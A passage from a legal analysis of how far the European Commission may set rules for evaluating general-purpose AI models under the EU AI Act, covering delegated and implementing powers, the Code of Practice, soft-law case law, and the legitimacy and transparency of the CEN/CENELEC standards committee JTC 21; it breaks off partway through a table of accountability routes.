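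- Article 53(5) covers methods of measurement and calculation for certain items in a model's technical documentation.
- Article 53(6) covers Annexes XI and XII, which list what providers must document.

None of these powers covers the evaluation methods in Article 55. The third lets the Commission prescribe how to measure two documentation items, the computation used in training and the model's energy consumption, because the legislature wanted "comparable and verifiable" figures for them. Since the legislature wrote a specific power for those measurements, it is hard to treat the lack of one for evaluations as an oversight. The legislature could also have added one in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), created several new delegated powers. Those powers concern high-risk systems, the bodies that certify them,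 and machinery.

Two of the existing powers could still affect evaluations indirectly. Under Article 51(3), the Commission could choose a benchmark for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities. Providers would have to pay attention to that benchmark, although it may be poorly suited to testing whether a model's safeguards work, even if it classifies models well.

The other indirect route is Annex XI, which already requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies, results, criteria and metrics. The Commission could amend it "in light of evolving technological developments" to require providers to report, for example, the number of attempts per task or the computing power used for elicitation. Having to report a low number of attempts might lead a company to make more. But the Commission could not use Annex XI to impose a minimum number, because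 the annex only covers what providers must document.

The Commission has shown little interest in using most of these powers. According to LexisNexis, the Commission's internal note on priorities for 2026 listed the systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting as "de-prioritised". It was unclear whether this meant the Commission would not adopt them that year.

### How far common rules could go

The Act lets the Commission write binding rules on evaluation by implementing act, but only as a fallback. Under Article 56(9), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, it may adopt common rules "for the implementation of the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55 if it first reverses its finding that the Code is adequate. The limits in the two judgments would then apply, affecting some rules much more than others.

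A Commission rule requiring at least 300 attempts at each dangerous task, with web access, would probably count as further detail, even though it also involves a judgement about risk. Article 55(1)(a) already requires "standardised protocols", and providers cannot follow a standardised protocol that does not exist.

A rule that every provider must hire independent evaluators for every systemic risk would be harder to defend. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, and Annex XI requires a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing where applicable. The legislature evidently considered outside testers and did not make them compulsory in every case. A provider could argue that the Commission was supplementing the Act if it removed that choice.

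A maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe would be the standard most vulnerable to legal challenge. The Act sets no acceptable level of risk, so the Commission would have to weigh public safety against the benefits of the model and the interests of its provider. That looks much like the political choice in the border case. The Commission does set numerical safety limits in other fields, such as maximum pesticide residues in food, so a number is not automatically an essential element. But in those fields the legislature expressly gave the Commission the power to set limits, along with criteria for using it. The legislature would probably have to do the same for AI models before the Commission could set a limit, and it might have to choose the level of protection itself.

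Providers have no such grounds for objecting to how the Commission arranges its own tests. Article 92(6) provides for implementing acts on the detailed arrangements for Commission evaluations, and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 is based on it. The Commission could probably have included its test methods in that regulation too. Its own testers would then have had to follow them, and providers would have known what to expect without having to use the same methods themselves.

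### The power to block a model in an emergency

Article 5(3) of that regulation, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, is open to challenge. The Commission cites Article 101(6) of the Act as the basis for the regulation's rules on proceedings, but that article covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order keeping a company's model off the market is not a procedural safeguard for that company, and it is odd to call it an arrangement for proceedings that have not begun. The regulation's recitals do not explain why the power in Article 5(3) is necessary.

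The provision looks weaker still when compared with the Digital Omnibus. When the legislature gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, it wrote the rules on inspections, binding commitments and penalties into the law, with the purpose, according to recital 33, of specifying and framing "certain essential elements" of those powers. It left only matters such as limitation periods and access to the file to implementing acts. The Commission adopted its rules on models twelve days after the date of the Omnibus, and they include a power over market access that the legislature had not written down for models. In the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, the legislature expressly provided for interim measures.

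The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case. The regulation then in force did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could take them because its decisions ending infringements might otherwise come too late to be effective. Action against a dangerous AI model might also come too late. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the legislature intended it to control access to the market. The Commission could therefore argue that interim measures only protect a power it already has. But the Court in *Camera Care* inferred the power to take interim measures from the legislation, so the Commission would have to show that the Act implies the same power. It cannot give itself that power by implementing act.

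### Ebers's argument against the Code

The best-known legal attack on the Code came in April 2025 from Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). The Code was then in its third draft. Ebers argued roughly as follows:

1. Once the Commission approves the Code by implementing act, following it will give providers a presumption of conformity, as harmonised standards do.
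2. The Court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so it will treat the Code the same way.
3. The Code must therefore respect the rule of law, but no proper procedural rules governed its drafting.
4. The draft adds duties that are not in the Act, such as external evaluation.
5. Implementing acts may not add to a law, so approving the draft unchanged would exceed the Commission's powers.

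The first step was wrong, because only harmonised standards give that presumption. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article published in early 2025 by a research chair on AI regulation in Grenoble, assumed, as Ebers did, that signatories to a code judged adequate would get the presumption. The legislature has since rejected the idea in recital 41 of the Omnibus.

This weakens the comparison with standards in the second step, because the presumption was one of the Court's reasons for treating standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott* (2016). The Court might still agree to interpret the Code if a national court asked it to, because it has long interpreted non-binding texts and the Act gives the Code a role in showing compliance. But the Court's interpreting the Code would not turn it into an implementing act. A Commission recommendation is also an act of EU law, and the Commission may use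 one to urge people to do more than the law requires.

The third step contains some fair criticism. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how standards are made, while Article 56 contains only a few general sentences about codes. Ebers described an overcrowded and hurried process in which academics, many without legal expertise, led the drafting, and standardisation experts had no meaningful part. He also complained that Parliament had no input and the member states no oversight. That was too strong, since the chairs met representatives of both and the AI Board assessed the final text, although neither Parliament nor the Council could veto it. A court can annul an act for breach of an essential procedural requirement, but only if such a requirement exists. Ebers showed more clearly that rules were missing than that any had been broken, so his criticism bears more on the Code's legitimacy than its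 legality.

Ebers's fourth step was the strongest, and external evaluation was his main example. He compared the draft with Article 55(1)(a) and recital 114 and found no duty to involve outsiders. The Commission now bases their involvement on Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which he did not discuss. That legal basis fits the draft he criticised fairly well, because the draft required external assessments of systemic risk. It fits the final Code less well, because the drafters narrowed the commitment to external *model evaluations*. Model evaluation falls under Article 55(1)(a), for which the preamble allows internal testing.

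The Commission can reply that evaluating the model is part of assessing the risk, so the two points overlap. This is plausible in particular cases. For example, if a company had badly misjudged its previous model, another purely internal evaluation might not adequately assess the next one. But that does not mean every provider has to hire outsiders for every systemic risk, and Ebers still seems right that Article 55 contains no such general duty.

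Ebers's other examples came from copyright. The draft asked providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected material in their data came from a web crawler that had obeyed website owners' instructions. It also asked them to reduce the risk that systems built on their models would repeatedly produce infringing content. The drafters dropped the first measure from the final Code but kept a version of the second.

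The Commission endorsed the Code by opinion, although Ebers thought the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it by implementing act. Providers began relying on the Code under Article 55(2). An opinion imposes no obligations, so the rule against supplementing a law by implementing act does not apply to it. The Commission therefore got most of the Code's practical benefits without subjecting the text to the legal test Ebers wanted.

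### Can a voluntary code ask for more than the law?

The simplest defence of the Code's additional duties is that the Code is voluntary. A company may promise more than the law requires, and if it does, it has little reason to complain that nobody could have forced it to. The Grenoble article partly supports this view. It describes codes as a way to commit to extra safeguards, as well as to comply with the law and spread good practice, and it calls the dispute over whether the Code may go beyond the Act a "false dichotomy".

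Providers choose whether to sign the Code, and it may contain commitments that exceed the legal minimum. But *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that if the Commission enforces these in the same way as legal duties, providers have less reason to promise anything extra. The paper suggests three possible remedies: declaring that additional commitments will not trigger enforcement beyond the legal baseline, creating a safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to keep their promises, or dividing the Code into core duties and aspirations.

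The final Code makes no such distinction for external evaluation, so a signatory cannot tell from the text whether external evaluation is a legal minimum or an extra promise. The Commission can fine a signatory for breaking the commitment only if doing so infringes the Act, and breaking a promise to do more than the Act requires would not be an infringement.

### What "general validity" meant

The dispute would have been more serious if the Commission had given the Code general validity before the Omnibus removed its power to do so. The Act never defined "general validity", and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* sets out two readings of it.

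Under the first reading, a generally valid code would bind every provider, including those that had not signed it. The authors compare this with German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to employers who took no part in negotiating it, so that they cannot undercut those who did. They find this reading more logical because the common rules that the Commission could adopt in place of an inadequate code would apply to every provider, and it would be strange for an adequate code to have a weaker effect. This reading would also stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by refusing to sign.

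On the second reading, general validity was only territorial. This reading comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which the Commission can make an approved code of conduct valid throughout the Union, though companies still choose whether to join. That power is useful because national authorities enforce the GDPR, and a code accepted in one country might otherwise have little effect in another. But the Commission alone supervises GPAI models, so general validity in this sense would have changed almost nothing. The GDPR is also not a helpful guide to practice, because the Commission had never used this power when the article appeared.

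Ebers's argument would have applied fully under the first reading, because an implementing act would have made every duty in the Code compulsory. A company such as Meta could then have challenged any duty that went beyond Article 55. It could also have objected to making any of the Code compulsory, because Article 55(2) allows providers that do not follow a code to show compliance by other adequate means. By removing that option, the implementing act would have contradicted the law it was meant to implement.

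The territorial reading avoids this conflict, which is a good legal reason to prefer it even though it leaves the power with little purpose. Recital 41 of the Omnibus also favours it, because the legislature justified the repeal by the codes' "limited legal effect". A recital from 2026 cannot settle what the legislature meant in 2024, but the question now matters mainly to historians of the Act. (Readers may still come across the old power, since artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the repealed sentence next to the new text.)

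### What guidance may and may not do

Most of what the Commission has produced on evaluation is soft law: guidelines, an opinion, a workshop report and a study. Article 263 TFEU, which allows actions to annul EU acts, excludes recommendations and opinions. In C-16/16 P, *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court applied this exclusion strictly. Belgium had challenged a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, partly because it thought the Commission lacked the power to issue it. The Court held the action inadmissible because the text was a genuine recommendation, judged by its wording, content, context and purpose. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, had proposed a more generous test because soft law can change people's behaviour without binding them, but the Court did not adopt it.

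However, the Court can find a measure binding whatever its label. The sea-patrol rules annulled in 2012 included "non-binding guidelines", but the Court treated these as binding because every Frontex operation had to include them in its plan. In C-57/95, *France v Commission* (1997), the Court annulled a communication on pension funds. The Commission had proposed a directive on the subject, withdrawn it when the Council could not agree, and then published the communication in mandatory language. The Court found that the communication imposed new obligations that the Commission had no power to impose.

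The July 2025 guidelines seem safe under this test because Article 96 tasks the Commission with explaining how to apply the Act, and the guidelines leave providers free to defend a different reading. The workshop report on external evaluators is safer still, since it only records the Office's current views. The answer would be different if the Office published a minimum score for evaluation teams and rejected every evaluation by a team below it without looking at the work. The score would then operate as a condition of compliance that is not in the Act, whatever the document was called.

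Non-binding texts can still have legal effects. In C-322/88, *Grimaldi* (1989), an Italian who had worked in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. Two Commission recommendations supported his claim. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts had to consider them, especially when they helped to interpret other rules. A judge in a dispute about a model evaluation would probably have to consider the Commission's guidelines too, but could disagree with them.

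The Commission's guidelines constrain the Commission more than anyone else. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider that followed the July 2025 guidelines could rely on this ruling if the Commission then applied a stricter standard to it. It could rely much less on the workshop report, because the Office warned that its views might change. Providers that follow less formal guidance therefore have less protection.

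Parties can also challenge guidance in court indirectly. In C-911/19, *FBF* (2021), the French banking federation objected to guidelines from the European Banking Authority on how banks should design and sell retail products. It could not ask the EU's courts to annul them, because they were not binding. But the French supervisor had announced that it would apply them, and the federation challenged that announcement before a French court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court agreed to examine whether the guidelines were valid. It held that even non-binding guidelines must stay within the powers the legislature gave the Authority, and it upheld the guidelines in this case.

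The judgment would not apply straightforwardly to the Commission. The Authority is an agency with narrowly defined tasks, whereas the Commission has a general power under the Treaty to adopt recommendations. The indirect route is also harder to use for AI models. It worked in *FBF* because a national supervisor had adopted the guidelines, but national authorities do not supervise GPAI providers, so they have little occasion to do the same.

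### Where the Commission is vulnerable, and to whom

The Commission has a firm legal basis for facilitating the Code, giving an opinion on it, explaining how it reads the Act, and changing the rules on classification and documentation by delegated act. Its authority is contestable when it treats something found only in the Code as a minimum for everyone, or blocks a model before opening proceedings. It has no power under the present Act to set general evaluation methods by delegated act.

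The most likely challenge would come from a company like Birch, the hypothetical provider that has not signed the Code. If the Commission fined Birch for failing to use external evaluators, Birch would have two months to ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the decision. The Commission would have to show that Birch's internal evaluation fell short of Article 55, and citing the Code or its own guidance would not be enough. It would therefore do better to base the decision on defects in Birch's tests, such as weak elicitation, and mention the lack of external evaluators only as a reason why nobody had noticed those defects.

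Alder, the hypothetical signatory, would find it harder to object to a duty it had accepted. It could still argue that the duty went beyond the Act and that breaking it was not an infringement. But it might be reluctant to, because it would be telling the court and the AI Office that it had never regarded one of its public commitments as legally required.

If the Commission blocked a model under Article 5(3), the provider could challenge the order and argue in the same action that the provision behind it was unlawful. Article 277 TFEU allows this argument even though the deadline for challenging the regulation itself passed in mid-October 2026. The provider could also ask the court to suspend the order while the case was pending, and a suspension may matter more to it than the final judgment.

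Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge any binding Commission act within two months, without waiting for an order or a fine and without showing that the act affects them. Parliament brought both of the leading cases on delegated and implementing powers, and it would be a natural challenger if the Commission adopted common rules that set an acceptable level of risk. It cannot use this route against an opinion or genuinely non-binding guidelines, so the Commission is less exposed to a challenge from Parliament if it avoids binding acts.

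National courts could still become involved through private disputes. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points to the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, under which it can be misleading for a company to advertise that it is bound by a code and then break a firm commitment in it. Depending on national rules, a consumer organisation or a competitor might bring such a case against a signatory, and this could lead to the first judgment on the Code's evaluation rules. The court might need to know what the Code means by a qualified independent evaluator, and it could ask the Court of Justice.

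## Is it more legitimate to leave the task to private standardisation bodies?

The Commission's authority has gaps, but the original plan to let CEN and CENELEC define an adequate evaluation also raises questions of legitimacy. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and since 1958 EU law has restricted what public authorities may delegate to such bodies. Their standards can also become part of EU law, although outsiders see little of the drafting.

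### What an EU authority may delegate

In the 1950s, the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, subsidised imported scrap metal with a levy on steel companies. Its executive, the High Authority, let two bodies set up under Belgian private law run the scheme and work out what each company owed. The Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged an order to pay, and the Court of Justice annulled the order in *Meroni* (9/56, 1958).

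The Court held that an authority cannot delegate more power than it has. The High Authority, for example, had to give reasons for its decisions but had not placed the two bodies under the same duty. The Court also held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use strictly against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the recipient can make policy, because that would be "an actual transfer of responsibility".

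Counting how often a model completes a dangerous task in 300 attempts would be permitted under this distinction, but deciding that a 1% success rate is acceptable looks much more like policy.

The Court relaxed the rule in C-270/12, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, had gained the power to ban short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. The United Kingdom objected that ESMA would have too much discretion. The Court upheld the power, even though using it calls for judgement, because the legislature had set precise conditions and judges could review ESMA's decisions. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that national authorities had not adequately addressed, and it had to review any ban at least every three months.

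This is of limited help to CEN and CENELEC, because the Court distinguished ESMA, which the EU legislature had created, from the private bodies in *Meroni*.

Lawyers disagree about whether *Meroni* applies to standardisation bodies. Defenders of the system argue that the Commission delegates nothing to them, because anyone may write a standard, companies may ignore it, and it has legal effects only once the Commission cites it. Critics reply that the Commission can accept or reject a standard but cannot rewrite it, so the committee that drafts it makes the real choices. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025, gives the critics some support. It notes that following a standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance, and that CEN and CENELEC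 will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

### Standards as part of EU law

The Court has not settled this dispute, but it came close in a case about a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built the centre with crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which can swell when exposed to air and water, and the building cracked. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock.

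In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because a standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. According to Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, people had until then seen standards as self-regulation outside the courts' jurisdiction. The Court relied on the presumption of conformity and on public control of the process. It reasoned that although a private body drafts the standard, the law's essential requirements strictly govern the text, and the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work.

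That reads like an answer to *Meroni*, although the Court did not mention the case. But it works only if the legal requirements actually constrain the drafters and the Commission supervises them. Leaving the task to private bodies is therefore easier to defend legally when their work is under closer public control.

The Court did not make the standard compulsory. The Irish judges could still decide under Irish contract law whether the rock was of adequate quality, regardless of any presumption based on the standard. By analogy, if a company sued an AI provider for breach of contract, the provider would not automatically win by having followed a harmonised standard.

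If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four cited standards, three of them parts of the toy standard EN 71. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell standards. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P). It held that the rule of law requires free access to the law, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright protects standards.

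If the Commission cited a standard on model evaluation, anyone could therefore ask for a free copy. But they could do so only after the committee had decided the standard's content, and the judgment does not settle whether the public may see the drafts, the minutes or the names of the drafters.

### Mandate and expertise

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making under the proposed AI Act would take place in standardisation. This matters more for a standard on AI than for one on crushed rock, because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. For example, a drafter who sets a maximum difference between a system's error rates for men and women is deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates.

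BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls the European standardisation system "ill-equipped" for newer challenges such as AI's risks to consumers. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, wants to keep decisions about ethical values and rights out of standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute questioned in 2023 whether JTC 21 had the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. It suggested that the Commission use common specifications for questions that standards do not cover, and that a new benchmarking institute address those that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

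The European Commission defends the system mainly by pointing to the expertise it requires. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and many of them work in industry. The Commission also considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part because they are the main users of standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance.

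This defence is convincing for questions of measurement, such as how many attempts make a result reliable, but not for how much risk the public should accept.

Consensus offers some protection, because a committee has to deal with sustained objections instead of outvoting them. But it encourages vague language. If a consumer group wants a maximum error rate of 1% and companies want 5%, both may accept a clause that lets each provider set and justify its own limit. The Code of Practice handles acceptable risk in much the same way, so a standard written by consensus could easily leave the same gap.

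The Commission's review is a third safeguard. It can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is less useful where the Act contains no criterion, as with acceptable risk.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against the influence of corporate lobbying, tested these safeguards in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The dispute began in December 2024, when the group sent the Commission questions for a report on AI standards. On 8 January, the European Commission (2025) replied that, as for the standardisation bodies, it was "not responsible for the content they produce" or for how they produce it. It acknowledged that including fundamental rights in product safety law might appear to be a new challenge.

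In May 2025, the group requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with agendas and minutes from one of its working groups. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered the request. The complaint, case 1974/2025/MIK, contained four demands:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
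- Minutes and working documents should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests represented.

The group took the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment to require openness throughout the process. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. Those rules include duties to declare conflicts of interest.

Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter contained 13 questions: five about the Commission's supervision, three about transparency and five about who takes part. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. To her, the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for the process seemed hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*.

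In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and assess the final drafts. It said its earlier answer had concerned technical content, which it has no power to write. It listed several improvements since *James Elliott*, including a new template for standardisation requests and guidance for the officials who check standards before citation. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on their progress and on how they have included small businesses and civil society.

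The Commission conceded almost nothing on openness. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations that cooperate on a standard. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them from revealing who else took part or who those people work for. The Commission reasoned that the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts, because they have no legal effects and are not yet part of EU law. It also said it was obliged to refuse disclosure because releasing drafts would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

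The first half of this argument is weaker than the Commission suggested. The Court found an overriding public interest in access to standards that are part of the law, but it did not rule out that other public interests could justify disclosure. Bills are not yet law either, but in *De Capitani* (T-540/15, 2018) the General Court annulled Parliament's refusal to release documents from negotiations on one. The Commission could reply that a standards committee is not a legislature and depends on selling its texts, but minutes and lists of names have little sales value.

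It was also unclear whether the Commission had the documents. In August 2025 it had told the group that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing the experts' affiliations. But it told the Ombudsman that five officials in the AI Office's regulation unit can log in to the platform that contains JTC 21's folders. The membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

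The Commission rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under that rule, AI providers could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. This is a fair objection to excluding industry, but it does not apply to publishing the names of experts' employers or consultants' clients, which would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission said that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

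Anjinho was not fully satisfied. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, notes that the Court had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency.

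The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standardisation bodies accountable, its review of their standards was meaningful, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters for every procedure that produces measures central to EU legislation. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open, and suggested ways to do so.

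The Commission can describe this as a success, but the finding covers only its supervision of CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions but not private associations. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the decision does not open JTC 21's minutes to the public.

### Who sits in JTC 21?

Neither side in this dispute has a reliable count of the interests in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members for its January 2025 report. Kroet reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of these came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society accounted for 9% of all members, about 13 people. The official list does not show employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory must have found them in other ways.

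The Commission said it had no official statistics and referred to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. These results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, where the public cannot check them. The Commission did not state in its reply how many experts answered or how large each category was.

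The two figures may differ because Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants together with companies, while a self-employed consultant who filled in the questionnaire might have ticked "independent". In the Observatory's data, 65 of the 143 members worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-corporate side would have had a majority of 72 to 71. The demand that consultants name their clients matters because neither count distinguishes a consultant who advises an AI company from one who advises a consumer group.

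Both figures may also describe only a small part of the committee. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) puts the membership at more than 1,000 experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would cover at most 14% of them. Many registered experts may do little, and a few who attend every meeting can shape a text more than hundreds of less active members.

Some public-interest groups hold influential positions. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions.

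These four groups receive about €4.2 million a year in EU grants on average, but that has to cover all their standardisation work, from AI to household appliances. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard for such groups to contribute to international standards. A large technology company, by contrast, can pay an employee to attend meetings for years.

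ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is one of the few regular sources of information for people outside the committee. The November 2025 issue announced a four-day plenary meeting in Copenhagen, with a report on its discussions to follow in the next issue. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. It is useful, but readers cannot see the minutes of the meetings, so they depend on the editors' account.

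### How private is the process?

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the EU tries to keep control of AI standards after handing over the drafting. They examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people between October 2024 and March 2025. They largely had to rely on whoever was willing to talk, and all the interviews were off the record, so other scholars cannot easily check what the interviewees said.

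They place the EU's relationships with standard-setters on a continuum. At one end is delegation, in which a private body gets its authority from a public authority, which can withdraw it. At the other is orchestration, in which the public authority enlists an organisation that has its own authority, and which it can only persuade or reward. CEN and CENELEC are in between. They need the Commission's recognition to write harmonised standards, but in 2015 these made up only about a fifth of their 19,000 standards, so they would still have plenty to do if the Commission stopped sending requests.

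The study distinguishes hard control, which relies on legal powers, from soft control, which relies on persuasion or support. The Commission has used both in JTC 21. Its hard powers include choosing the topics, setting deadlines and refusing to cite a standard. Its softer methods include paying for civil society's participation and sending officials to meetings to explain the Act. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the Commission has, "by its own admission", intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights.

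So the process is less private than its critics or the Commission's first reply suggested, which strengthens its legal position under *James Elliott*. But the study warns that such intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. If officials decide the outcome in a working group, the result can no longer be called an independent consensus of experts, and it has not gone through the public procedures that would apply if the Commission had written the rule itself.

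The Commission has much less control over international standards. Under agreements with the global bodies ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards in Europe, with or without changes. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 51 participating members, including the national standards bodies of the United States, China and Russia. By November 2025 it had published or started 82 AI standards, about 20 of which overlapped with JTC 21's plans. European citizens are only one of many groups with an interest in these standards. The Commission can refuse to cite them, as it refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management.

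The balance between public and private control may soon change. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the current rules (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications and allow other standards organisations to contribute.

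That last change might let specialists in model evaluation take part without first joining the traditional committees. But shorter deadlines favour organisations that can quickly assign staff to a project. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business groups welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation of smaller companies. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

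### What would apply to general-purpose models

The Ombudsman's inquiry concerned standards for high-risk systems, the only ones the Commission has requested under the Act. If JTC 21 also wrote a standard for evaluating GPAI models, it would work under the same confidentiality rules, and the Commission would probably review the result in the same way. The finding of no maladministration would therefore reassure the Commission somewhat, but several of the problems would be worse for GPAI models.

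The Act gives drafters much less guidance on frontier models than on high-risk systems. The requirements for high-risk systems fill several detailed articles, while Article 55(1) consists of four short points. In *James Elliott*, the Court relied on the idea that the law's requirements strictly govern a standard. That idea is hard to defend when the law requires only "standardised protocols" and drafters have to decide which attackers testers should imitate. If *Meroni* applies to standardisation bodies at all, a frontier evaluation standard would be more open to challenge under it than almost any standard for high-risk systems.

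The drafters would also be closer to the companies they regulate. The standards for high-risk systems may apply to thousands of organisations with different interests. The Code's drafters expected their Safety and Security chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and some likely providers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, already have employees in JTC 21. Those employees could help write the tests for their own companies' models, and the public might not find out, because the committee does not publish affiliations. The AI Office, by contrast, chose the Code's chairs partly for their lack of financial interests, and the chairs' names were public.

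The public-interest groups in JTC 21 represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. None of them specialises in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Much of the expertise on these threats is in government agencies, which can join through their national standardisation bodies but may not want to discuss them in a committee of more than 1,000 people.

Openness is more difficult for standards on evaluating AI models. Under *Public.Resource.Org*, the public can demand access to a cited standard, but publishing one that included the questions for testing models on biological weapons could help an attacker and would soon make the test useless. The Commission could refuse to release the standard on grounds of public security, an exception that no other public interest can override. Providers would then have to follow a law that the public could not read. The sensible solution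 would be to put the method in the standard and keep the questions elsewhere, but then someone outside the standardisation process would have to choose them.

A harmonised standard would have stronger safeguards after publication than the Code does. Parliament or a member state could lodge a formal objection, and national courts could ask the Court of Justice what the standard means. But outsiders would see less of the standard while it was being written. The AI Office published three drafts of the Code and received hundreds of comments on the first two, whereas JTC 21 normally opens a draft to public comment only once, near the end.

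The Commission says it cannot change individual rules under either route. The Ombudsman has opened a separate inquiry into possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, the Commission had told the complainant that it could only assess the Code as a whole and not amend individual provisions. It also says that it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard. In either case, people who object to a particular evaluation rule may find that those who wrote it have no public mandate, and that the Commission, which has one, says it cannot change the rule.

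A standard that covered only measurement and documentation would avoid most of these objections, because it would use the committee's expertise without asking it to set public policy.

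## Who can hold the Commission to account for its choices?

Anyone who objects to an evaluation rule has more or fewer ways to fight it depending on the instrument that contains it. Parliament can veto a delegated act but has no vote on guidelines, and a provider can challenge a fine in court but not a workshop report. The main controls over five instruments are:

| Instrument | European Parliament | Member states | Providers | Citizens and civil society |
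|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Can veto it, revoke the power behind it or sue | Can veto it or revoke the power through the Council; any state can sue | Can comment on the draft; can sue if the act directly affects them | Can comment on the draft; can rarely sue |
| Implementing act | Can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but cannot block it; can sue | Vote on the draft in committee; any state can sue | Can usually comment; can sue if the act directly affects them | Can usually comment; can rarely sue |
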